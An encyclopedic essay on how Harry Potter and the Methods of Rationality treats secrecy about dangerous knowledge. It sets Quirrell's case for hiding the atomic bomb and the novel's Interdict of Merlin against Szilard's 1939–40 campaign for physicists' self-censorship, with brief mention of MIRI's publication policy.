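# Secrecy about dangerous knowledge in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and its parallels in AI safety

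## The novel, its author and the idea of dangerous knowledge

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who helped to found the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Yudkowsky published it free online, a few chapters at a time, from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. He took the characters and Hogwarts, the school of magic, from J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books, but in his version a scientist brings Harry up, and the boy arrives at Hogwarts planning to run experiments on magic.

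Much of the plot depends on what characters keep secret. A teacher argues that physicists should have hidden the discoveries behind the atomic bomb, an ancient spell prevents the strongest magic from being passed on through books, and Harry withholds some of his own discoveries. In 2018, three years after the last chapter was published, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded adopted a rule that kept most of its new results internal. The novel may have influenced such rules or may only resemble them.

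### Publication and readers

The novel has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Yudkowsky wrote the first 365,000 words in nine months while working on other things, by his own account in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in the fan wiki Fanlore. After chapter 63 he slowed down enormously, which he blamed partly on reading his reviews and promising readers a schedule. Fanlore gives the end date as March 2014 in one place and March 2015 in another. The later date is right, since a reader writing about the novel in *Books : reviews* (2015) on 14 March 2015 noted that chapter 122 had gone up that day.

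The novel's audience was large for fan fiction. By early 2017 readers had left nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net, where it first appeared, and Fanlore counts full or partial translations into fifteen languages. Volunteers recorded the whole text as a podcast with 110 voice actors. A 2018 crowdfunding campaign in Russia raised about 175,000 US dollars from 7,278 backers to print the translation in three volumes, though Rowling and her agents refused a Russian publisher that wanted to sell it commercially. Interest has continued since the serial ended, and in March 2026 its Goodreads page showed about 25,000 people who wanted to read it.

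Moore (2015), recommending the novel on the website Clearer Thinking, found it informative and funny whether or not one has read Rowling's Harry Potter series. But when a journalist suggested that Yudkowsky remove the borrowed setting and sell the result, he replied that the story makes sense only against the background of her books.

### Yudkowsky and his institute

Yudkowsky signed the chapters "Less Wrong", after LessWrong, the group blog about human reasoning that he had founded. A short biography in a free e-book edition, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, dates from the years of the serial and introduces him as Research Fellow and Director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This small nonprofit later shortened its name to the Singularity Institute and then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, as *LessWrong*, an article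 in the sceptical encyclopedia RationalWiki, also records. Its founders expected machines to surpass people in general intelligence one day and feared that such machines might pursue goals disastrous for people. The institute's researchers worked on theory rather than building commercial AI systems. They looked for ways to specify what goals a very capable machine should have and to make it keep them.

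Yudkowsky used the novel to support the Singularity Institute, promoting it in his chapter notes along with the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that runs courses in reasoning. He also tied the speed of publication to donations. When a reader offered 10,000 dollars, Yudkowsky asked for the donor's name so that he could work out how near the fund was to the threshold for faster updates, according to an exchange reproduced on Fanlore. The economist James D. Miller, himself a donor to the institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in 2012. Some fans found the arrangement distasteful and compared the enterprise to a cult. The novel brought the institute readers and money, but this is not evidence about how the institute's researchers later decided what to publish.

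### The story

Spoilers follow, including the villain's identity and the ending.

In Rowling's books, Harry Potter is an orphan whose aunt and uncle mistreat him. The dark wizard Lord Voldemort killed his parents, tried to kill the infant Harry and vanished in the attempt. In Yudkowsky's version, his aunt is married to Michael Verres-Evans, a professor of biochemistry at Oxford, and they give Harry tutors and as many books as he wants. The story covers his first year at Hogwarts, which begins in 1991.

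Secrecy comes up before Harry has seen any magic. In *Chapter 1* (2015), his aunt claims that a whole magical world exists out of sight, and Harry thinks, "How could anyone keep something like that a secret?" Explaining the secrecy with more magic seems to him a suspicious excuse. He proposes a test: if a Hogwarts professor can show the family real magic, his father will concede, and if not, his aunt will. Minerva McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, comes to the house, lifts Harry's father into the air and turns herself into a cat. Harry protests that she has violated the conservation of energy.

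At Hogwarts, Harry makes two friends his own age. Hermione Granger, the child of non-magical parents, beats him in every class except broomstick riding and joins his experiments. Draco Malfoy, the son of a former Death Eater, as Voldemort's followers are called, has grown up believing that wizards of pure descent are superior. Harry teaches him scientific method partly to undermine that belief. Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster, plays the eccentric and wise old wizard. Professor Quirrell, who teaches defence against dark magic, becomes the mentor whose mind Harry finds most like his own.

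Harry makes one discovery about Transfiguration and another about Dementors, and each gives him something to hide. Transfiguration, which McGonagall teaches, turns one object or substance into another. The change ordinarily wears off, so a careless mistake can be fatal. Dementors are the hooded creatures that guard the wizard prison, Azkaban. They drain happiness from anyone near them unless a witch or wizard can hold them off with a protective spell, the Patronus Charm.

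Quirrell later persuades Harry to help free a prisoner from Azkaban, and some months after that a troll enters the school and kills Hermione. Near the end of the year Quirrell takes Harry captive and reveals that he is Voldemort, whose spirit has possessed the teacher's body all along, and that he arranged Hermione's death. He needs Harry's help to obtain the Philosopher's Stone, which makes Transfigurations permanent. When Dumbledore tries to trap him outside time, Voldemort puts Harry in danger, and Dumbledore traps himself instead. Voldemort then restores Hermione to life with Harry's help, as he had promised.

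Voldemort has also heard prophecies that Harry will endanger the world, so before ordering Harry's death he makes him swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. At this point Yudkowsky stopped and set his readers an exam. They had sixty hours to find a way for Harry, naked and holding only his wand, to survive thirty-six Death Eaters and Voldemort, or they would get a shorter and sadder ending. Harry survives using the Transfiguration technique he had kept secret from Voldemort. He kills the Death Eaters, wipes Voldemort's memory, and stages the scene so that the public will believe a false account of the battle.

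Letters that Dumbledore left behind then explain much of his seemingly eccentric behavior. He had read prophecies that nobody else knew, used them to steer events, and staked the future on Harry. In *HPMOR* (2025), an interview with Gretta about how he wrote the book, Yudkowsky described the result as an exchange of roles in which Harry takes over from Dumbledore as the mysterious old wizard. Harry, who had wanted to settle everything by open experiment, finishes the year with a headmaster's secrets to keep and a false story to maintain.

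### Information hazards and three reasons for a secret

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises because true information spreads or because somebody learns it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term and classified such risks into many types. For example, a family that posts its holiday dates online pleases its friends, but a burglar who reads the post learns when the house will be empty. Correcting false information can remedy the damage it does, but true information can't be corrected. Most families who post their dates are not burgled, so the person deciding whether to post has to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely larger loss.

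People who keep quiet about dangerous knowledge can have quite different reasons, and three of them recur in the novel.

Some knowledge could cause mass harm. If a discovery would let a single person kill thousands, anyone might misuse it, and nobody can vet everyone. The secret has to be kept from strangers, colleagues and sometimes friends, since each person who knows it can pass it on. It may also have to be kept indefinitely. Quirrell uses the standard example, the atomic bomb.

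Other knowledge may be harmless to the world at large but must be kept from an enemy. Harry's Transfiguration technique saves him because Voldemort has not prepared for it. Such a secret can be shared with trusted allies, who may need it, and keeping it is no longer useful once the enemy has found out or the fight is over. This kind of secrecy also serves the keeper's own interests most directly, so a claim to be protecting the world deserves some suspicion when silence also protects the speaker's advantage. Both reasons for secrecy can apply to the same discovery, such as a new weapon.

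Finally, knowledge can hurt the person who learns it. A witch or wizard who learns the truth Harry works out about Dementors can no longer cast the ordinary Patronus Charm, and so loses a protection with no enemy involved. People keep such a secret to protect those who don't know it. Those people could in principle decide for themselves whether to learn it, if someone could tell them what kind of harm to expect without revealing the harmful part. Yudkowsky faced a trivial version of this problem when publishing the novel. Some readers wanted warnings about distressing scenes, but the warnings would have spoiled the plot for others. He put them on a separate page, where only readers who chose to look would find them.

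A secret is easier to tell than to take back. In *Chapter 46*, Harry reflects that "you couldn't untell a secret" and decides that he should at least think for a while before telling this one. The difficulty of taking a secret back is a good reason to wait when telling it could do grave harm and a delay would do little. It is a much weaker reason to stay silent forever, because anyone who could have used the knowledge goes without it in the meantime.

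### Whose views the characters express

In a note before the novel's first chapter, Yudkowsky stated that all the science in the story is real, but warned that beyond science "the views of the characters may not be those of the author". He added, "Not everything the protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom", and cautioned that the advice of darker characters may be "untrustworthy or dangerously double-edged". The wording is the same in a copy of *Chapter 1* that a reader saved in April 2015, a month after the novel ended, and in the copies in Fandom's *MOR Chapter 1* and Fanlore.

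The statement that the views "may not be" the author's allows that some of them are, and calling the advice double-edged implies that it can help as well as harm. A reader therefore cannot take Quirrell's case for secrecy as Yudkowsky's position, but also cannot dismiss it merely because Quirrell turns out to be a murderer.

Critics have doubted that the distance between author and characters is real. One reader quoted on Fanlore compared the novel to Ayn Rand's fiction, in which the story serves as a vehicle for a worldview, and complained that the characters are mouthpieces for short lectures. Yudkowsky's comments give the complaint some support on the subject of reasoning. On the *More Info* page of the novel's official site, he tells readers who want to know everything Harry knows to read his essays on LessWrong. He adds that a hero of this kind of fiction should succeed by patterns of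 thought that readers could adopt. He meant Harry's methods as lessons, at least when Harry uses them well.

The same does not follow for the characters' decisions about what to hide. Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry is himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", a boy who charges ahead and makes mistakes while trying to do right. He described Quirrell as an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry. Yudkowsky therefore knows even the villain's way of reasoning from the inside, which would explain why Quirrell's speeches persuade. He also said in the interview that a conflict is more interesting when both sides have strong arguments, and that he set out to make every character impressive. An author who works this way will write good arguments for positions he rejects, so a persuasive speech is poor evidence that he agrees with it. His writing outside the story and his institute's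 actions are better evidence of his own views on secrecy.

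## Quirrell's argument that physicists should have hidden the atomic bomb

Quirrell makes his case for secrecy in Chapter 20, early in the school year. He has just taught Harry how to lose by having older students beat him in front of the class and forbidding him to resist. Harry, who thinks the lesson did him good, comes to talk to Quirrell afterwards, and Quirrell asks what his ambition is. Harry replies that he wants to understand everything important about the universe, use that knowledge to become omnipotent, and rewrite reality, starting by becoming a scientist.

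Quirrell, appalled, tells Harry that Muggles, the people without magic, will kill everyone one day. When Harry asks whether he means nuclear weapons, Quirrell almost shouts his answer. He argues that fools who can't stop meddling die early, from lesser dangers, and that those who live learn to keep certain secrets from anyone without "the intelligence and the discipline" to discover them alone. He says all powerful wizards understand this, even the worst Dark ones. In his view, the physicists who discovered the secret of nuclear weapons told "their fool politicians" instead, and now everyone lives under the threat of annihilation.

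Harry had never considered that nuclear physicists should have formed a conspiracy of silence, and he wonders whether they would have had passwords and masks. He also reflects that physicists may already be keeping any number of destructive secrets, of which only the bomb got out, since the world would look the same to him either way. He tells Quirrell that he will have to think about it, because good scientists learn not to dismiss a new idea as soon as they hear one they dislike. The two then discuss space travel, and neither examines the argument again in the chapter.

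### The argument step by step

Quirrell is angry when he says all this, but there is a real argument in it, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Reckless people who experiment with dangerous things die of the smaller dangers before they reach the great ones.
2. The people who survive have learned restraint.
3. Anyone who finds a great secret unaided is therefore both clever and disciplined.
4. A person who merely hears the secret has shown neither quality.
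5. So the discoverer should tell nobody who could not have found it alone.

The best part of Quirrell's argument is his point about merely hearing a secret. A physicist needs years of training to see how a bomb might work, but a politician can read the conclusion on one page and pay other people to build it. The politician gets the result without whatever effect the training had on the physicist's character.

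But training in physics did little to weed out reckless people, as Quirrell's argument requires. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study of the wartime nuclear programmes by an Oxford philosopher, recounts how the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team split uranium nuclei in 1934 but believed they had made new, heavier elements. They were handling the process that powers the bomb and met no lesser danger in doing so. A reckless physicist could have done the same work as safely as a careful one, so surviving it was not evidence of discipline.

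Magic may really kill the careless, but even among wizards, survival shows only that someone is careful with their own life. Quirrell half admits this when he says that the worst Dark Wizards keep such secrets too. He is himself an example, since few characters in the novel are more intelligent or disciplined, and he uses both qualities to murder people. He also remarks that even Voldemort never used nuclear weapons, perhaps because he didn't want to rule over ash. Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, so he is talking about himself, and this motive would restrain him only as long as he still hoped to rule.

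A secret can also have several discoverers, although Quirrell talks as if it had only one. Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, became public knowledge in January 1939. The chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei, made fission a possible weapon. Ord writes that only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before, but that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each arrived at the idea independently within about a week of hearing about fission. Each of them met Quirrell's standard for knowing the secret, and each could have given it away. If five groups make a discovery and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. With ten groups, it is 35 per cent.

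Under Quirrell's rule, the discoverers also appoint themselves keepers of the secret, and nobody outside the group knows enough to object if they misjudge a danger or use the secret for their own ends. Politicians may be fools, but in a democracy people can at least vote them out.

Harry's afterthought, that the world would look the same to him if physicists had kept other secrets, is only partly right. Outsiders hear only of the secrets that escape, so the bomb by itself doesn't prove that scientists can't keep quiet. But the absence of any sign of other secrets doesn't show that they exist. Harry should see this, since he protests earlier in the same conversation that Quirrell can't count every possible observation as confirming his theory. Secrecy also leaves traces for people who know where to look. According to Ord, Soviet scientists worked out in 1940 that the Americans must be building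 a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals.

### Szilard's campaign for silence in 1939

Quirrell seems unaware that physicists did try to form a conspiracy of silence. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from interviews and the participants' papers in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article in *Physics Today*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, led the attempt.

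Szilard, one of the two people who thought of the chain reaction early, had the idea in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien, and some suspected that he wanted money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. When Katja Grace asked the historian Alex Wellerstein about the patent in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), he called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". Before fission was discovered, Szilard had no experiment to support him, so his colleagues had little reason to trust his word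 and stop publishing.

Szilard had a much better case for secrecy after the news of fission. By then he was in New York, and he asked Fermi, who was working at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would happen and taking precautions. People often disagree about uncertain dangers in this way, and more intelligence on either side doesn't settle the disagreement.

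On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

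The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent off their papers the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that the majority should decide. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing them.

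Szilard's friends then worked out a scheme. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would hold them back. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but agreed to the plan.

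Joliot-Curie's team refused. In early April they cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, then cabled again that they would publish. Weart lists their reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They feared that scientists who published first would eclipse them, and that they might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken American news release suggesting that the secret was already out, and they assumed that privately circulated manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

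On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson warned the British government. Three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin, and by the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Weart concludes that Szilard's group came within an inch of success and failed disastrously. The failure did bring governments in, but "within an inch" seems to overstate how close the group came. Three physicists had thought of the chain reaction in about a week, so French silence would have gained some months at best.

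### Telling the politicians

Quirrell complains that physicists told politicians, as Szilard himself did. In the summer of 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August, that the Germans might be working on an atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein thinks this is exaggerated. The letter led to a small committee that paid for some experiments, and he doubts that the timeline would have changed much without it. In his account the turning point came in 1941, when a visitor from Britain convinced American science administrators that a bomb was practical. The British work on the bomb began with two physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had written their government a secret memorandum instead of publishing.

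These scientists wanted to keep the knowledge from Hitler and wanted an Allied government to act on it, so their plan for secrecy included telling officials. Quirrell wants to keep it from every politician, because any of them might use it.

Quirrell's argument has some merit. The Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars, more than any group of physicists could have paid, so if physicists in every country had refused to explain the bomb to their governments, probably nobody would have had one in 1945. But that would have required silence from German scientists too, and some of them were writing to ministries within days of the French paper. An American physicist who kept quiet would have been betting that no German would talk. Germany's programme turned out to be far behind, but nobody in America knew that in 1939, and with Hitler on the other side a wrong guess would have been catastrophic.

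### When the silence held

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Papers continued to appear in the United States, which was still neutral. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Szilard thought young physicists should be compensated for this sacrifice, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries.

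Two other unpublished results mattered more. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons down and keep the reaction going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi not to publish it. At Princeton, Louis Turner predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could be split. He did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper.

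Weart believes that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly later in 1940 and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Ord's account gives some reason for caution, since Soviet scientists published on graphite as a reactor material and the countries that could have used the information seem not to have noticed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's study of Szilard for the institute, concludes that the secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was so far behind for other reasons.

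In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step toward plutonium. They did so because they hadn't connected their work on new elements with fission, not out of defiance. This is a problem for Quirrell, who assumes that anyone able to make a dangerous discovery will recognize the danger.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the outcry helped settle the argument over secrecy. By then Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, had found a way to set up the secrecy Szilard wanted. Breit sat on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group had imposed total censorship on American fission research. The government took no part, though an admiral had suggested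 in April that the physicists censor themselves as they saw fit.

Several things had changed since the previous spring. Breit wrote from inside the Academy, so his request carried more authority than a telegram from two refugees. Because the editors cooperated, a single physicist who disagreed could no longer break the silence just by sending in a paper. Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so physicists who kept quiet would no longer lose credit. Above all, the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure, but that he now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". Fermi and Lawrence were as able in 1939 as in 1940, so their behaviour changed because of the danger and the new arrangement for withholding papers.

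Even then, the secret held only for a time. Soviet spies learned of the plutonium route in 1943, and Ord estimates that breakthroughs in the American and British programmes usually leaked after roughly two months to two years. The physicists also lost control of the secrecy they had begun. Wellerstein describes how it gradually moved from individual self-censorship to review by journals, then to civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 to army secrecy. He says the people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

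### Whether Quirrell speaks for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky gave this speech to the character who turns out to be Voldemort, a choice that can be read in two ways. One is that Quirrell is stating Yudkowsky's own view. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 reads it this way in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, calling the speech typical of Yudkowsky and his fear of AI, and Quirrell a "mouthpiece for the author". Harry's behaviour lends this some support. In chapter 20 he only promises to think about Quirrell's argument, though the review says he agrees with it. But in chapter 21 he adopts a milder version of the idea when, as the review reports, he recruits Draco into a secret scientific society called the Bayesian Conspiracy. Members may learn only as much as their training has prepared them for, and must not pass it on to the untrained.

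MIRI published Grace's study of Szilard seven months after the novel ended. It had commissioned the study to check whether the familiar story of Szilard was true and whether it held lessons for advanced AI. The institute clearly thought the precedent was relevant, but that doesn't mean it agreed with Quirrell, and Grace's findings on secrecy were mixed.

On the other reading, the speech is a temptation. Shortly before it, Quirrell asks Harry why he should care about the suffering of innocent bystanders, and what they have ever done for him. Harry laughs and says this was about as subtle as Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, which he remembers as one long appeal to his sense of superiority. Quirrell asks whether he should make his traps less obvious, and adds, "I can work on that." A few minutes later he tells Harry, who plans to be a scientist, that some knowledge belongs only to people clever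 enough to find it, and this time Harry is intrigued. A commenter in the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 16*, on LessWrong, reported that Yudkowsky was puzzled by how long many readers took to decide that Quirrell was Voldemort. If so, he expected readers to be suspicious of Quirrell's speeches well before the end.

The second reading fits the scene better, but Yudkowsky may still have seen some merit in the argument. To trap someone as clever as Harry, it would need to contain a good deal of truth, and the fear of annihilation behind it is reasonable. The chapter doesn't make clear how much secrecy Yudkowsky thought that fear could justify.

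### The charge of elitism

The reviewer su3su2u1 calls chapter 20's position on knowledge "weirdly elitist", arguing that plenty of nuclear physicists are dangerous and that intelligence doesn't make anyone less likely to drop a bomb. The reviewer adds that research depends on the open exchange of ideas, so hiding some of them slows down everything else. Somebody also has to decide what is dangerous and who gets into the conspiracy. The reviewer doesn't say the position is necessarily wrong, but thinks it is a difficult one that deserves a real discussion, which the chapter doesn't provide.

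Part of this criticism applies more to Harry than to Quirrell. Quirrell asks for intelligence and discipline, while Harry thinks only of people "not smart enough to be a nuclear physicist". Harry's version is plainly elitist, and it is also wrong, because Voldemort would pass the test. Adding discipline to the test helps only a little, because Voldemort is disciplined too.

The best reply is that people can restrict dangerous knowledge without ranking each other's minds. Breit's committee sorted papers, clearing harmless ones for publication and sending sensitive ones to a limited number of people working on the problem. Fermi, a Nobel laureate, followed the same procedure as everyone else, and a physicist who didn't receive a sensitive paper had no reason to feel judged unworthy. This reply doesn't answer the reviewer's question about who decides, because Breit largely appointed himself.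 It also doesn't justify the Bayesian Conspiracy, in which Harry judges who is ready for what.

The reviewer su3su2u1 also faults the novel for recommending secrecy while blaming secrecy for the decline of wizardry, where powerful spells can pass only from one living wizard to another. This could be a contradiction, as su3su2u1 thinks, or it could be Yudkowsky's own objection to Quirrell, since the wizards have lived under something close to Quirrell's rule for centuries and have lost much of their magic.

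## The Interdict of Merlin: a ban on learning dangerous spells from books

The Interdict of Merlin prevents wizards from learning the strongest magic from books. It ruins one of Harry's experiments in *Chapter 23* of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). He explains to Draco that even if you read a powerful wizard's notes from beginning to end, "they won't make sense to you", and that the knowledge has to pass from one living mind to another.

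The Interdict acts on readers rather than writers. In Harry's account, wizards do leave notes on powerful spells, but readers can't learn the spells from them. The reviewer su3su2u1 instead describes the Interdict as preventing wizards from writing such spells down. An ordinary censor has to find every copy of a dangerous book, because a single missed copy can still spread the knowledge. Under the Interdict, a library could lend out notes on even the most dangerous spell and no borrower would learn it from them.

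For a new and very powerful spell, the rule works like this:

1. The witch who invents the spell can cast it and write notes on it.
2. A stranger who reads the notes, that year or centuries later, can't learn the spell from them.
3. The witch can teach the spell to a pupil in person, and the pupil can teach it to others.
4. If everyone who knows the spell dies without teaching it, the spell is gone, even if the notes survive.
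5. Another witch can still invent it again from scratch.

The Interdict doesn't cover ordinary magic, so Hogwarts pupils can work from textbooks, and Hermione learns sixteen spells just by reading. The castle's talking portraits of long-dead wizards can describe the past, but presumably they can't teach the strongest spells, since a portrait is not a living mind.

The fan-made HPMOR Wiki describes the Interdict as a magical bond over the entire world, imposed by Merlin, the wizard of Arthurian legend. He is said to have sacrificed his life and his magic to create it. A legend is weak evidence even within a story, but if this one is true, Merlin made the sacrifice alone, and everyone since has lived under a decision he can't revise. The wiki's editors know of no way to disobey the Interdict directly.

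### Which spells the ban covers

Harry describes the restricted spells only as "powerful". Yudkowsky gave a narrower definition in an answer on Stack Exchange, where he wrote that the Interdict applies to magical secrets that could lead, directly or indirectly, to wide-scale catastrophes if someone revealed them. He added that he doesn't regard his own answers as canon "when they haven't been recorded in the text itself". His answer is good evidence of what he had in mind, but readers can prefer Harry's wording without contradicting the novel.

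The two versions give different results for a spell that is powerful and harmless, such as a very strong healing charm. Harry's version would keep it out of books, while Yudkowsky's would let anyone read it. In practice the difference may be small, because "indirectly" covers a great deal. Yudkowsky's two examples of arts that the novel implies were lost because nobody could record them are making the Deathly Hallows (three legendary magical objects from Rowling's books) and raising Hogwarts. A wizard who could raise a castle could probably do terrible things with the same art, and the same is true of most knowledge that gives a person great power over matter. Yudkowsky also thought the ban might cover the Patronus secret, the truth about Dementors, though it causes nothing like a nuclear explosion.

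Some readers thought the Interdict had a flaw, because Tom Riddle, the boy who became Voldemort, learns from a book how to make a horcrux, a magical device that lets a murderer survive his own death. They asked how he could read the instructions if the Interdict blocks powerful magic. One reader also asked why books contain such spells at all, and why anyone would believe a written recipe for the Philosopher's Stone.

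Yudkowsky's narrower scope resolves most of this. Books contain spells because most spells aren't dangerous enough for the Interdict to cover, and he cites the original horcrux spell as an example of fairly strong magic that a wizard can learn by reading. The answer is consistent but a little strained. A horcrux protects only one person and doesn't itself cause mass deaths, but by making Voldemort so hard to kill, it indirectly contributed to a war. If "indirectly" is broad enough to cover castle-building, it is hard to see why it leaves out the horcrux spell.

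Some other readers thought Riddle learned the spell, or at least his improved version of it, from a living teacher after all. Another suggested that the ban doesn't stop a reader who has already worked out most of what a text contains, so Riddle, who was brilliant, could have filled in the rest. The Interdict would then closely resemble Quirrell's rule for physicists, and it too would have failed to stop Voldemort. A wizard who believes in the Interdict has good reason to distrust any written recipe for the Stone that he can follow.

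### Harry and Draco test why wizards are weaker

The Interdict first comes up in the story as an obstacle to an experiment. Draco has grown up believing that wizards are weaker than they were in the days of Hogwarts's founders because pure families have married Muggles and Squibs (people from wizarding families who can't cast spells). Harry wants him to test this belief. Together they write out possible explanations: magic itself is fading, wizards' blood is weakening through intermarriage, or wizards are losing the knowledge of how to cast powerful spells. Harry adds less likely ones, including bad childhood diets, interference from Muggle technology, and strong wizards having fewer children.

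Harry's part was to look for spells that wizards had instructions for but could no longer cast. If magic or blood were failing, old books should contain many of them. If wizards were forgetting spells, the instructions would have been lost too. He found no uncastable spells, which would have pointed to forgetting, but then he learned that the Interdict prevents anyone from learning the strongest spells from books. Nobody would teach a spell aloud once it had stopped working, so Harry would have found no uncastable spells even if magic were fading. He marked the result inconclusive and told Draco so before looking at Draco's data.

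In one of the three other tests, Draco asks the castle's oldest portraits what spells first-year pupils used to cast, and other portraits help translate because English has changed so much. The spells were about as strong eight centuries ago as they are now. Harry treats this as weak evidence, since wizards could be losing only the more powerful magic.

The next test is about inheritance. Harry predicts that if wizards need two copies of a single gene, then Squibs have one copy and about a quarter of the children of two Squibs will be wizards. If magic depended on many genes, most of those children would be Squibs and only a few would be wizards. Draco has tracked down 28 such children, and six were wizards, where Harry's prediction was seven. The match is good, but the sample is small and far from random, since Draco found it by asking portraits to ask their acquaintances who would admit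 to knowing Squibs. With six out of 28, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 per cent. The result is strong evidence against Draco's belief only if mixed blood would have produced far fewer wizards than that.

Finally, Harry asks how they could measure magic without measuring wizards, and Draco suggests magical creatures, which should also be weaker if magic were fading. The boys question a chain of portraits from the twelfth, fourteenth and seventeenth centuries about Dementors, phoenixes, dragons, trolls and house elves. Harry worries that the creatures most dependent on magic might have died out, so he also asks for the most powerful ones the portraits have heard of. The list contains only one species the boys don't recognize, which wizards exterminated. Creatures seem as strong as ever, so Harry rejects the idea that magic is fading and concludes that wizards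 are losing knowledge.

The Interdict spoils the test that should have settled whether magic is fading or knowledge is being lost, but it also explains why lost knowledge would stay lost. Muggles can often recover a forgotten technique from a book, but wizards can't recover their strongest spells this way. Harry still counts his failed search slightly in favour of lost knowledge, "Interdict of Merlin or not". He is right to give it a little weight, because some demanding spells fall outside the ban, and a few of those should have become uncastable if magic were fading.

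Harry reasons by elimination, though, so his conclusion is only as good as his list of explanations. He never questions whether the decline happened, and legends about dead wizards may have been exaggerated. The Interdict also can't explain why teachers failed to pass on what they knew. Some readers have argued that wizards are bad at preserving knowledge in general, pointing out that nobody in the story seems to have heard of a wizard university.

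The spoiled test also helps Harry manipulate Draco. Because it left open whether magic is dying, Draco spends the chapter terrified that it is. Harry privately admits that he kept Draco's mind on that possibility, although he neither lied nor exaggerated any result. Once Draco is no longer afraid, he realizes that the same evidence has destroyed his belief in pure blood. Harry then reminds him that he promised not to tell his father. Their discovery thus becomes a secret just after they conclude that wizards grew weaker by losing knowledge.

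### Slytherin's basilisk

Salazar Slytherin, one of the school's founders, found a way round the Interdict. According to the HPMOR Wiki, he taught his lore to a basilisk, a giant serpent, and hid it in the Chamber of Secrets beneath the school. Descendants who could speak to snakes and found the chamber could learn from it directly. The Interdict explains why Slytherin left his heirs a monster instead of a book, a question Quirrell puts to Harry in the novel.

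The trick obeys Merlin's rule because the basilisk has a living mind. Slytherin teaches the basilisk and the basilisk teaches the heir, without anyone learning from writing. In Rowling's books, a well-fed basilisk can live for at least 900 years, according to *Basilisk*, an entry in the Harry Potter Lexicon, a reference site about her world. If a human teacher passes on a secret after about forty years, one basilisk replaces more than twenty teachers in a row. Yudkowsky may not have kept Rowling's figure, but his story needs a similar lifespan because Slytherin lived many centuries before Riddle.

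Even su3su2u1, who dislikes most of the novel, lists this among its clever reworkings of Rowling's plot. In her books the basilisk is mainly a weapon for killing Muggle-born pupils, but Yudkowsky's rule gives Slytherin a sensible reason to keep one under a school.

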